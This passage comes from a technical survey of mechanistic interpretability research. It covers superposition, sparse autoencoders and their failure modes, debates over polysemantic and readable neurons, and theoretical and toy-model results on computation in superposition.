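| Linear map, then ReLU | which features are on, for most random sets of about $k$ | $k \log d$ |
| Sparse optimisation | the values of any $k$ active features, exactly | $k \log(d/k)$ |

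The guarantee for random sets is probably the most relevant to trained networks, because they need to work on the inputs they receive, not on every possible one. However, it assumes that features turn on independently, which is not true of features in real text.

A layer can hold exponentially many features, as the logarithms suggest, only if the number of active features stays fixed as the total grows. If each feature is instead active with a fixed probability $p$, the number of active features grows with the total. Elhage and colleagues show that the number of features can then be at most proportional to $m/(-p\ln p)$. For features that are active once in a thousand inputs, this is about 145 per dimension, up to a constant factor.

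### Features that occur together

In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues linked features into bundles that were always on or off together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in pictures of animals. The trained networks put a bundle's features at right angles when there was room and side by side when there was less. With even less room, they stored only the sum of two linked features and lost the difference. Features that never occurred together tended to share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions.

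This could make networks easier to read on a narrow range of inputs. If the features that occur together in legal contracts are nearly orthogonal, someone who studies only contracts can mostly ignore superposition. Their description would not extend to other text, where different features are active along overlapping directions.

Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which overlap between correlated features is useful. If two features usually occur together, picking up a little of one while reading the other can make the reading more accurate. When dimensions were scarce, or when training penalised large weights, their models arranged correlated features in clusters and circles. Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar circles in language models for the days of the week and the months of the year, and described each circle as a single two-dimensional feature. But Prieto and colleagues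 built such a circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, so we cannot tell from the shape alone whether a circle of months is one feature or twelve.

Superposition also makes it harder to say what counts as a correct reading of the model. If a method finds one direction where a person expects two, the method may have failed to separate them, or the network itself may use only one.

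### A possible cause of scaling laws

The loss of language models falls predictably as they grow, a pattern known as a scaling law. Liu and others (2025), discussed by Shi and colleagues, propose superposition as a cause. If a model stores nearly all its features in overlapping directions, most of its loss should come from interference. The squared overlap of two spread-out directions averages $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width, so doubling the width should roughly halve that part of the loss. Their toy model behaved this way, except that when feature frequencies fell off steeply enough, the loss followed a different power of the width.

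They then examined openly available language models and found that the loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured overlaps only in the unembedding, not in the intermediate layers, where most of the computation happens. Many mechanisms could produce an exponent near 1, so the match is suggestive at best. The evidence would be stronger if changing the amount of interference in a model of fixed width changed the loss by the predicted amount.

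### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy model the feature directions are the columns of $W$, and anyone can look them up. In a trained language model nobody knows the features or their directions, and has only the activations $h$. A sparse autoencoder tries to work back from these. It is a second network with many more hidden units, called latents, than $h$ has dimensions. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used computes

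$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i z_i v_i$$

and its training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert v_i \rVert$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most latents at zero. If training succeeds, each direction $v_i$ matches one of the model's feature directions, and $z_i$ gives the value of that feature. The set of all $v_i$ is the dictionary.

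Templeton and colleagues trained three of these, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model by Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Many latents were easy to interpret. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Changing such latents altered the model's output in the expected way. But 65% of the latents in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

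Even that figure is not a count of the model's features, because several latents may represent one feature, one latent may represent several, and the roughly one third of the variance left unexplained may contain features that the dictionary missed. A larger dictionary may not be enough to find them. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to results from dictionaries of different sizes for the model Gemma 2 9B, and Shi and colleagues reproduce that curve. Extrapolated to a dictionary of unlimited size, the curve leaves about 19% of the variance unexplained.

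### Do the dictionaries find the right directions?

Games provide a partial check, because we know what a model of a game ought to represent. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tested autoencoders on a transformer trained on lists of chess moves. Using the latents of the best autoencoders, they could reconstruct the board position with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a transformer with random weights, so the autoencoders had picked up something the model had learned. Linear probes trained to find the same properties scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed some of what was there.

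Artificial data allow a stricter test. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents on sparse combinations of them. Two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 true directions, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence that the directions are right. Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions under the same conditions.

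Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real language models while restricting what the autoencoders could learn. They froze the dictionary directions at their random starting values, froze the encoder, or kept the directions within about 37 degrees of where they started. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on a common test of interpretability, in which a language model predicts when a latent is active from a description of it, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 on detecting a named concept with a single latent, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on making targeted edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72.

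This is a serious problem for those tests and any claim that rests on them, but it does not make all dictionaries worthless. The handicapped autoencoders still learned their remaining parameters, and the editing test distinguished good from bad at only one of the three sites examined. On another task, Makelov and colleagues (2025) changed a few latents to try to control how GPT-2 small works out who received something in a sentence. A dictionary with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones.

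### Splitting, absorption and changes between runs

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. This can happen even when there are no finer features to discover. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Makelov and colleagues, who generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions and found that a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents.

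Absorption is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to extract rules. Suppose that one feature is "starts with S" and another is "is the word *short*", with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1 at right angles. A dictionary with one latent for each feature would activate both for "short", at a penalty of 2. Giving the second latent the direction $w_1 + w_2$ and keeping the first one off for this word reduces the penalty to $\sqrt 2$, with an equally exact reconstruction. The latent that seems to mean "starts with S" then has unexplained exceptions.

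Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this in Gemma-2-2B, according to Shi and colleagues. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". When they removed the latent for "short" itself, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 logits, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. A later design, in which small parts of the dictionary must also work on their own, cut the absorption rate in first-letter tests from 0.49 to 0.05.

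Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can also learn different latents if they start from different random values. The amount of overlap varies; in one comparison by Leask and colleagues (2025), cited by Shi and colleagues, 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a close counterpart in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, these unstable latents still span roughly the same few dimensions in each run, so the runs may recover the same small subspace but divide it into different directions. A rule about one such direction would not carry over to a retrained autoencoder, even though the language model had not changed.

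### Is there superposition in language models?

The faults of autoencoders make superposition hard to confirm, because the most direct proof would be to recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions and show that they belong to the model rather than the autoencoder. But these faults are not evidence against superposition, and the two features in the example of absorption do not even overlap.

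Some of the support comes from older work on word embeddings. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recount that the vector for "tie" is approximately a sum of more basic vectors, the most important of which relate to clothing and to sports results. More recent evidence comes from comparisons between models. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) studied how similar two networks look when they represent exactly the same features along different overlapping directions. For random directions, they showed that two standard similarity measures give a score of about $m/d$ when the number of features, $d$, is much larger than the number of dimensions, $m$. Two networks with ten times as many features as dimensions would score only about 0.1, despite representing the same features. In simulations, such pairs could even score lower than networks that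 shared only some of their features but compressed them less.

If networks store features in superposition, separating those features should make different networks look more alike. Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders on pretrained vision models and found that the latents of different models matched better than the raw activations did. They report the same for language models. Both results fit the prediction, though the comparison depends on how well the autoencoders recover the features. The results also matter for whether a network has a single correct reading, because two networks could follow the same rules about the same features even if neither their weights nor their activations look similar. The similarity would appear only after someone had found the directions that represent those features in each network.

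## Neurons with several meanings, and whether superposition explains them

Researchers could avoid the errors of sparse autoencoders by reading a network's neurons directly. Most gave up on this because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of input, which often seem unrelated. Superposition became the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish that explanation, argued that it was mostly wrong.

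### Cat faces, car fronts and Korean text

The best-known examples come from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that many of the network's neurons could be understood individually. The weights showed how the network built a circle detector from curve detectors, and a car detector from wheel and window detectors. But one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In one circuit, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next layer. The article concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons, and that later neurons would recover it.

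Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations.

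### Rival explanations

If superposition is the cause, cats and cars share a neuron because the network represents more features than it has neurons, and because cats and cars rarely appear together. The pairing is then close to arbitrary.

Another possibility is that the network has enough neurons for its features but represents them along rotated directions, which don't line up with individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives some support for this in AlexNet, an older image classifier. AlexNet's principal components, which are directions at right angles that capture as much variance as possible, gave better explanations than its neurons did. Rotation is harder to defend as a general account, because a nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which should push training toward features that line up with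 neurons.

Features could also come to share a neuron by chance. Training starts from random weights and may strengthen the response of whichever neuron already responds a little to a feature. If each of 100 features is assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs of features will share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons remain free.

The loss function can also favour polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models with activations so sparse that superposition was impossible, and individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so the loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, about 0.82 nats. If the neuron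 turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the two solutions have the same loss.

In that example, any pairing works equally well. But if the correct token were the same for A and B, a neuron that responds to both would lower the loss to 0.35, while one that responds to A and C would leave it at 0.69. This pressure therefore favours neurons that group inputs requiring similar outputs.

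Observers may also have missed a property that the inputs share. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. An older introduction, *What are polysemantic neurons*, reports that when researchers generated images to activate such a neuron strongly, they found only cats and cars. If the neuron detected "sleekness", the images should have included snakes or ferrets. The same result is evidence against the V-shape explanation, because if a V were enough by itself, some of the images should have shown one on other objects.

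Cammarata's main proposal in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one pattern and then extends step by step to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think they were unrelated.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

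| Explanation | Inputs that share a neuron | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Any that rarely occur together | Later neurons recover each feature from a combination of neurons |
| Rotated features | Any | A rotation of the activations separates all the features |
| Chance at the start of training | Any | Retraining gives different pairs, and mixing persists with neurons to spare |
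| Cross-entropy loss | Often those with similar consequences | Mixing persists when superposition is impossible |
| Missed property | All those with the property | New inputs with the property activate the neuron |
| Recursive generalization | Neighbours in a chain | Earlier versions of the network contain the intermediate steps |

More than one of them could be true, even of the same neuron.

### Retrained vision models

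In 2020 researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. Afterwards, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If they had been hard to interpret because the network had too few neurons, they should have remained so after retraining.

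Cammarata also trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several neurons for specific kinds. The small networks apparently used coarser categories rather than combining unrelated things. This fits recursive generalization better than superposition, although the finding depends on Cammarata's own judgement of what is legible. An image classifier may also be an easier case than a language model, which has far more to represent. The original network's last layer has 1,024 neurons and there are about 1,000 image categories, so it has room for roughly one neuron per category.

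When Cammarata re-examined the car-to-dog circuit, he found no later neuron that used the combination supposed to represent the car. This removes the main reason for calling the circuit an example of superposition. It was the only such circuit in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. This does not affect the toy models of superposition.

The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained. Cammarata followed the least legible neurons in those layers during training and found that their responses expanded in reasonable ways to related features. This kind of observation would support recursive generalization, but the evidence would be stronger with a count of how many neurons did and did not develop this way.

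### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Neurons in current language models usually have a gate. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one of them through SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and multiplies the results:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Because $u \cdot x$ can have either sign, the same neuron can add or subtract its vector. Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles" and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

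Counting a neuron's poles separately makes it appear to have fewer meanings. In the earlier example of two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension, each pole represents only one feature, yet the two features are in superposition. A high proportion of poles with a single meaning therefore doesn't rule out this kind of superposition.

The estimate also depends on which activations are considered too weak to count. For example, one neuron activates most strongly on text about the *Titanic* and weakly on topics such as other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata calls these related, but a stricter judge might count several meanings. Some apparent extra meanings came from a fault in the tool, which used only earlier text and so did not show that the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". Cammarata presents the audit as preliminary and its percentages as rough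 indications.

The 1.7% and 90% figures also can't be compared directly, because they measure different things. The 1.7%, from 2023, is the share of neurons for which a short explanation captured more than half the variance, while the 90%, from 2026, is the share of poles with one main function. The models and tools differ too. Scoring GPT-2 and Qwen3-32B with the same tools and criteria would show how much of the change comes from the models themselves.

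### Circuits made of neurons

Better methods account for at least part of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that could control subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, as in "The parents … are". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the output, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured $m$, the difference between the logits of the correct verb form and the wrong one, and computed

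$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

A score of 1 means the kept units reproduce the full model's preference. "Faithful" here means matching only the model's output, not necessarily its computation.

Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layer, after a matrix has mixed the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and neurons did as well as the latents of sparse autoencoders. Removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of the preference.

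This weakens the case for rotated features, since a rotated code should require many more neurons than latents. It is weaker evidence on whether each neuron has one meaning, because the sentences followed four simple templates, and a neuron that helps with agreement in them might do something unrelated in other text.

### Three measurements on one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. It tests whether neurons are sparse, describable and predictable in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

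For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 in each layer. The loss rose by 2.9%. In a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. Different neurons are kept for different tokens, so the result does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are unnecessary. The kept neurons are also not necessarily readable, since a network in superposition could concentrate its effects in its strongest activations too.

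The 92.2% leaves out a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not alter. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. They then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number:

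| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models have lower losses, so a 2.9% limit allows them a smaller absolute increase. Even so, anyone explaining a single prediction has many more activations to consider in a large model, even if each one is clear. inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. They have not checked this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and warn that it may not hold there.

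In another test, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. A description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from most other passages, but perhaps not from passages about Utah. The 95% figure is also a poor guide to how often the judge would be right when it predicts firing in ordinary text. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, the neuron will fire in only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out.

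A good score also needs a comparison with something that should fail, such as random directions described with the same effort, to show how far neurons outperform them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several interpretability methods yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues' results support this concern, since their handicapped autoencoders scored almost as well as trained ones on a similar prediction test.

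The simulation test is more demanding because it requires predicting how strongly a neuron fires from its description, and errors in those predictions affect the model's output. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with the predicted values. This recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 1 unit and at most 0.8 could be restored, the replacement would recover 0.58. We can't infer from replacing one neuron what would happen if descriptions replaced thousands at once, because their errors could add up or partly cancel.

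The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that something in the description activates the neuron, though other things may activate it too.

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by the other parts of the network that caused and used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Colorado does have tornadoes, so people could disagree about whether the two roles are related.

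### Reading neurons by their output

If a neuron is read as a rule, its condition can cover inputs that look unrelated even when its effect is simple and always the same. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel's author. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, because the program is called John the Ripper. The neuron's automated description covers only when it activates and does not mention John.

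If superposition made a neuron serve two unrelated features, the neuron would add something for both whenever it fired, because its output vector is fixed. Other neurons would then have to cancel the unwanted part. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is some of the best evidence against heavy superposition among neurons, at least for concepts their method can detect in an output vector.

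In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the neurons are useful without further training, but a single neuron often misses part of what the model represents about harm.

### What the critics dispute

*Media Monitor* also summarises three objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability. IBTimes UK's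 *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

After Potts made this criticism, Tigges and colleagues published measurements for one model that go well beyond a hunch. Hilton's figure does not contradict Cammarata's, because someone could know the main function of 90% of the neurons and still be unable to explain how thousands of them together produce a proof or a lie. Of the five conditions for a rule set, readable neurons would help most with dividing the weights into parts and stating what each part does. They would not show that the parts combine predictably or that the whole description is short. Cammarata accepts that the findings are not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

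The choice of text is another concern. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire results are based on and proposes harder ones, such as gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Descriptions that hold only for ordinary text would be of limited use, since people often want to interpret a model to predict how it will behave in unusual situations.

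### Readable neurons and superposed features together

A network can have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. An MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so if most of the neurons have separate meanings and each adds its own vector to the stream, some of the vectors must overlap. If later layers can recover the separate values, the stream is in superposition even though each neuron has a single meaning. A forum comment, *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, similarly claims that features outnumber dimensions in every layer, even though some features involve only a few neurons.

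Within an MLP layer, neurons that are readable individually can also form a distributed code. In Hinton's coarse coding, each unit stands for an identifiable tile, but only the combination of active units gives the exact position of a dot. Similarly, one neuron for sports cars and another for Japanese cars could together represent Japanese sports cars. Cammarata's small vision models, with their coarser categories, may work this way. The description of each neuron would then be correct but would leave out any information that later layers get from the combination.

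### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Superposition and recursive generalization both predict that features separate in larger networks, so changing a network's size cannot by itself show which explanation is right. They differ on which features share a neuron in smaller networks. Researchers could test this by training small language models on text in which they control how often two unrelated topics appear together. If superposition is the cause, the topics should share neurons more often when they never occur together. If recursive generalization is the cause, sharing should depend mainly on how similar the topics are.

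People can find some connection between almost any two things after the fact, so similarity should be judged blind. One could show raters pairs of jobs, some from the same neuron and some drawn at random from different neurons, without saying which are which. If the same-neuron pairs did not look more closely related than the random pairs, that would be evidence against Cammarata's account. The opposite result would rule out arbitrary packing but not every kind of superposition, since Prieto and colleagues found that networks sometimes overlap correlated features because the overlap is useful.

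The most direct experiment would repeat the car-to-dog circuit check on many circuits in a language model. Researchers would look for a feature that no single neuron represents, remove only the combination of neuron activations that carries it, and see whether later layers lose that feature while the neurons keep their main functions. If this happened often, a list of neuron descriptions would omit part of the computation, even if every description were accurate.

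## Computing with shared weights, and the interference it causes

Superposition lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions, but a network also has to compute new features from the stored ones. Suppose one feature is "the text is in French", another is "the last word was a noun", and the network needs a third that is on only when both are. No linear readout can compute this AND, because if the readout is 0 when neither feature is on and 0 when only one is, it must also be 0 when both are. A ReLU neuron can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, as the "both on" neuron in the XOR network did. But giving each pair of features its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

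A layer computes in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. In such a layer, the weights that carry out one rule, even one as simple as an AND, also carry out many others.

### More ANDs than neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs with far fewer neurons than pairs. It works like this:

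1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for each connection.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it is active only when at least two of its inputs are on.
3. To read off "A and B", average the activations of all the neurons connected to both A and B.

For example, suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each input connects to each neuron with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons will be connected to both input A and input B. On average, only 1.25 of those will also be connected to a third input, C.

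| Inputs that are on | What the 25 neurons do, on average | Readout for "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| A | none is active | 0 |
| A and B | all have an activation of 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1.25 have an activation of 1 | 0.05 |
| C and D | 0.06 have an activation of 1 | 0.0025 |
| A, B and C | 1.25 have an activation of 2, the rest 1 | 1.05 |

So 10,000 neurons compute 499,500 ANDs with small typical errors. By chance, some pairs will share few neurons, or share too many of them with a third input. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues use a connection probability of $\log^2 d/\sqrt m$ for $d$ inputs and $m$ neurons. Each pair then shares about $\log^4 d$ neurons, and a width of order $\log^8 d/\varepsilon^2$ keeps every error below $\varepsilon$.

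The proof assumes that $d$ is large, that each feature is either on or off, and that the number of features on at once stays below a fixed limit. Shi and colleagues point out that $\log_2^8 d$ is already about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the theorem does not give a practical estimate of how many neurons a real network would need. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer must first read them off approximately, and the width grows to about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

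Hänni and colleagues also proved that one can read the AND of any two input features from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. To do so, one adds the activations of the neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts those of the rest. A probe that finds "French and noun" in a layer is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that combination, since the probe might have worked before training.

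Trained networks need not use the sparse design. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 neurons on all the ANDs of 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time. Every neuron ended up connected to every input, with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to which weight they have for each input. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, the groups respond as follows:

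| Weights for A and B | Neither on | Only A on | Only B on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Each neuron is noisier than in the sparse design because it responds to every input, but the readout averages over many more neurons. Newgas estimates that the dense layer is more accurate than the sparse one when few inputs are on. The dense layer formed even when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own. The network computes "A and B", but a search for a small set of connections that does so would not find one.

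### A lower bound from counting

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how far neurons can be shared. They consider one architecture that must be able to compute any list of $d'$ ANDs, in any order, given the right parameters. Different lists need different parameters, so there must be at least as many parameter settings as lists. Reordering a single list alone gives $d'!$ lists, so the parameters must contain at least $\log_2(d'!)$ bits, or roughly $d'\log_2 d'$.

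For 100,000 ANDs, this comes to about 1.5 million bits. With 8 bits per parameter, the network needs about 190,000 parameters, which is the size of a matrix connecting 435 neurons to 435 others. In general, the number of neurons needed to compute $d'$ ANDs must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{d'\log d'}$, whereas storing $d'$ sparse features takes only about $\log d'$ dimensions.

The bound on bits does not depend on the activation function, and a version of it holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction, below one half, of a specified set of inputs. To turn this into a bound on neurons, Adler and Shavit also assume a constant number of bits per parameter and a constant number of square weight matrices. Their bound is weaker if the network may give the outputs in any order. They also designed a network that comes close to the limit, computing any such list exactly with about $\sqrt{d'}\log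 d'$ neurons if at most two inputs are on. The required width grows exponentially with the number of inputs allowed to be on.

Adler and Shavit's bound applies to an architecture that must handle every list of ANDs, and it does not limit any one specialised network. The layer designed by Hänni and colleagues can therefore be narrower. With inputs in superposition, it computes the ANDs of all pairs, about $d^2/2$ of them, with a width of about $\sqrt d$, far less than the square root of the number of ANDs. Shi and colleagues explain that this is a different task because "all pairs" is a single fixed list, so the parameters do not have to specify which ANDs to compute.

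The bound implies that rules may not be much shorter than weights. Writing down a list of ANDs means naming two inputs for each, which also takes a number of bits proportional to $d'\log d'$. If a network comes close to the limit, its rules will be about as long as its parameters, even if every rule is clear.

### The dispute over compressed computation

Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have found computation in superposition in a trained network. The network's task, which they called compressed computation, was to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features with only 50 ReLU neurons. The obvious strategy is to give 50 of the features a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this strategy would give, and it seemed to treat all the features alike.

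Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network represented its inputs as slightly overlapping directions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Each output therefore received a little of every other feature, and the neurons had to correct for this. Their actual target was

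$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the corrections for the overlaps. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared, even in a network that had first been trained with the mixing. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the space of the 50 leading eigenvectors of $M$. The network was apparently lowering its loss by fitting part of $M$, not by computing extra ReLUs. The exact mechanism is still unclear. A network they built by hand from $M$ reproduced the general pattern of losses but did not do as well as the trained one.

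In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Heimersheim was also an author of both earlier papers. The network still learned only half of the 100 features when trained with squared error, but it learned all of them about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

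A fourth-power loss penalizes large errors more heavily than squared error does. Suppose a network can either have an error of 1 on half its outputs and none on the others, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 for the first option and 0.64 for the second, so ignoring half the features is better. With fourth powers the averages are 0.5 and 0.41, so sharing weights across all the features is better. Every exponent tested from 2.5 to 8 had the same effect.

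The researchers also explained how the network worked. Each feature activates a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights decode the codewords and are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, a matrix that undoes them as nearly as possible. To test this explanation, the researchers placed the activations produced by one feature on the neurons of another feature's codeword. The strongest output was then always the second feature.

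The network has 10,000 weights, but a table of codewords and three numbers (the input weight inside a codeword, the input weight outside it, and the scale of the output weights) are enough to build a network with only 1.13 times the original's loss. Ignoring half the features gives 28 times the loss. Other codewords with little overlap work about as well, so the choice of neurons hardly matters. The table and three numbers are close to what a reader of weights would want, because they are short and also predict the result of an intervention. However, the outputs are about a fifth too small on average, because shrinking them also reduces the interference with inactive features.

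I consider the dispute settled for these toy networks. The original network probably did not compute in superposition, and the one trained with fourth powers did.

 

Language models are trained with cross-entropy on much richer tasks, so neither toy network shows how much of a language model's computation is in superposition. Some indirect evidence comes from error correction. In a deep network that computes in superposition, small errors would build up unless some layers corrected them, and Hänni and colleagues include such layers in their design. They cite a finding that GPT-2 small's outputs barely change when its activations are changed slightly, which they call weak evidence of error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer evidence, also from perturbing activations, that large language models correct errors in specific features.

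### Why virtual weights overlap

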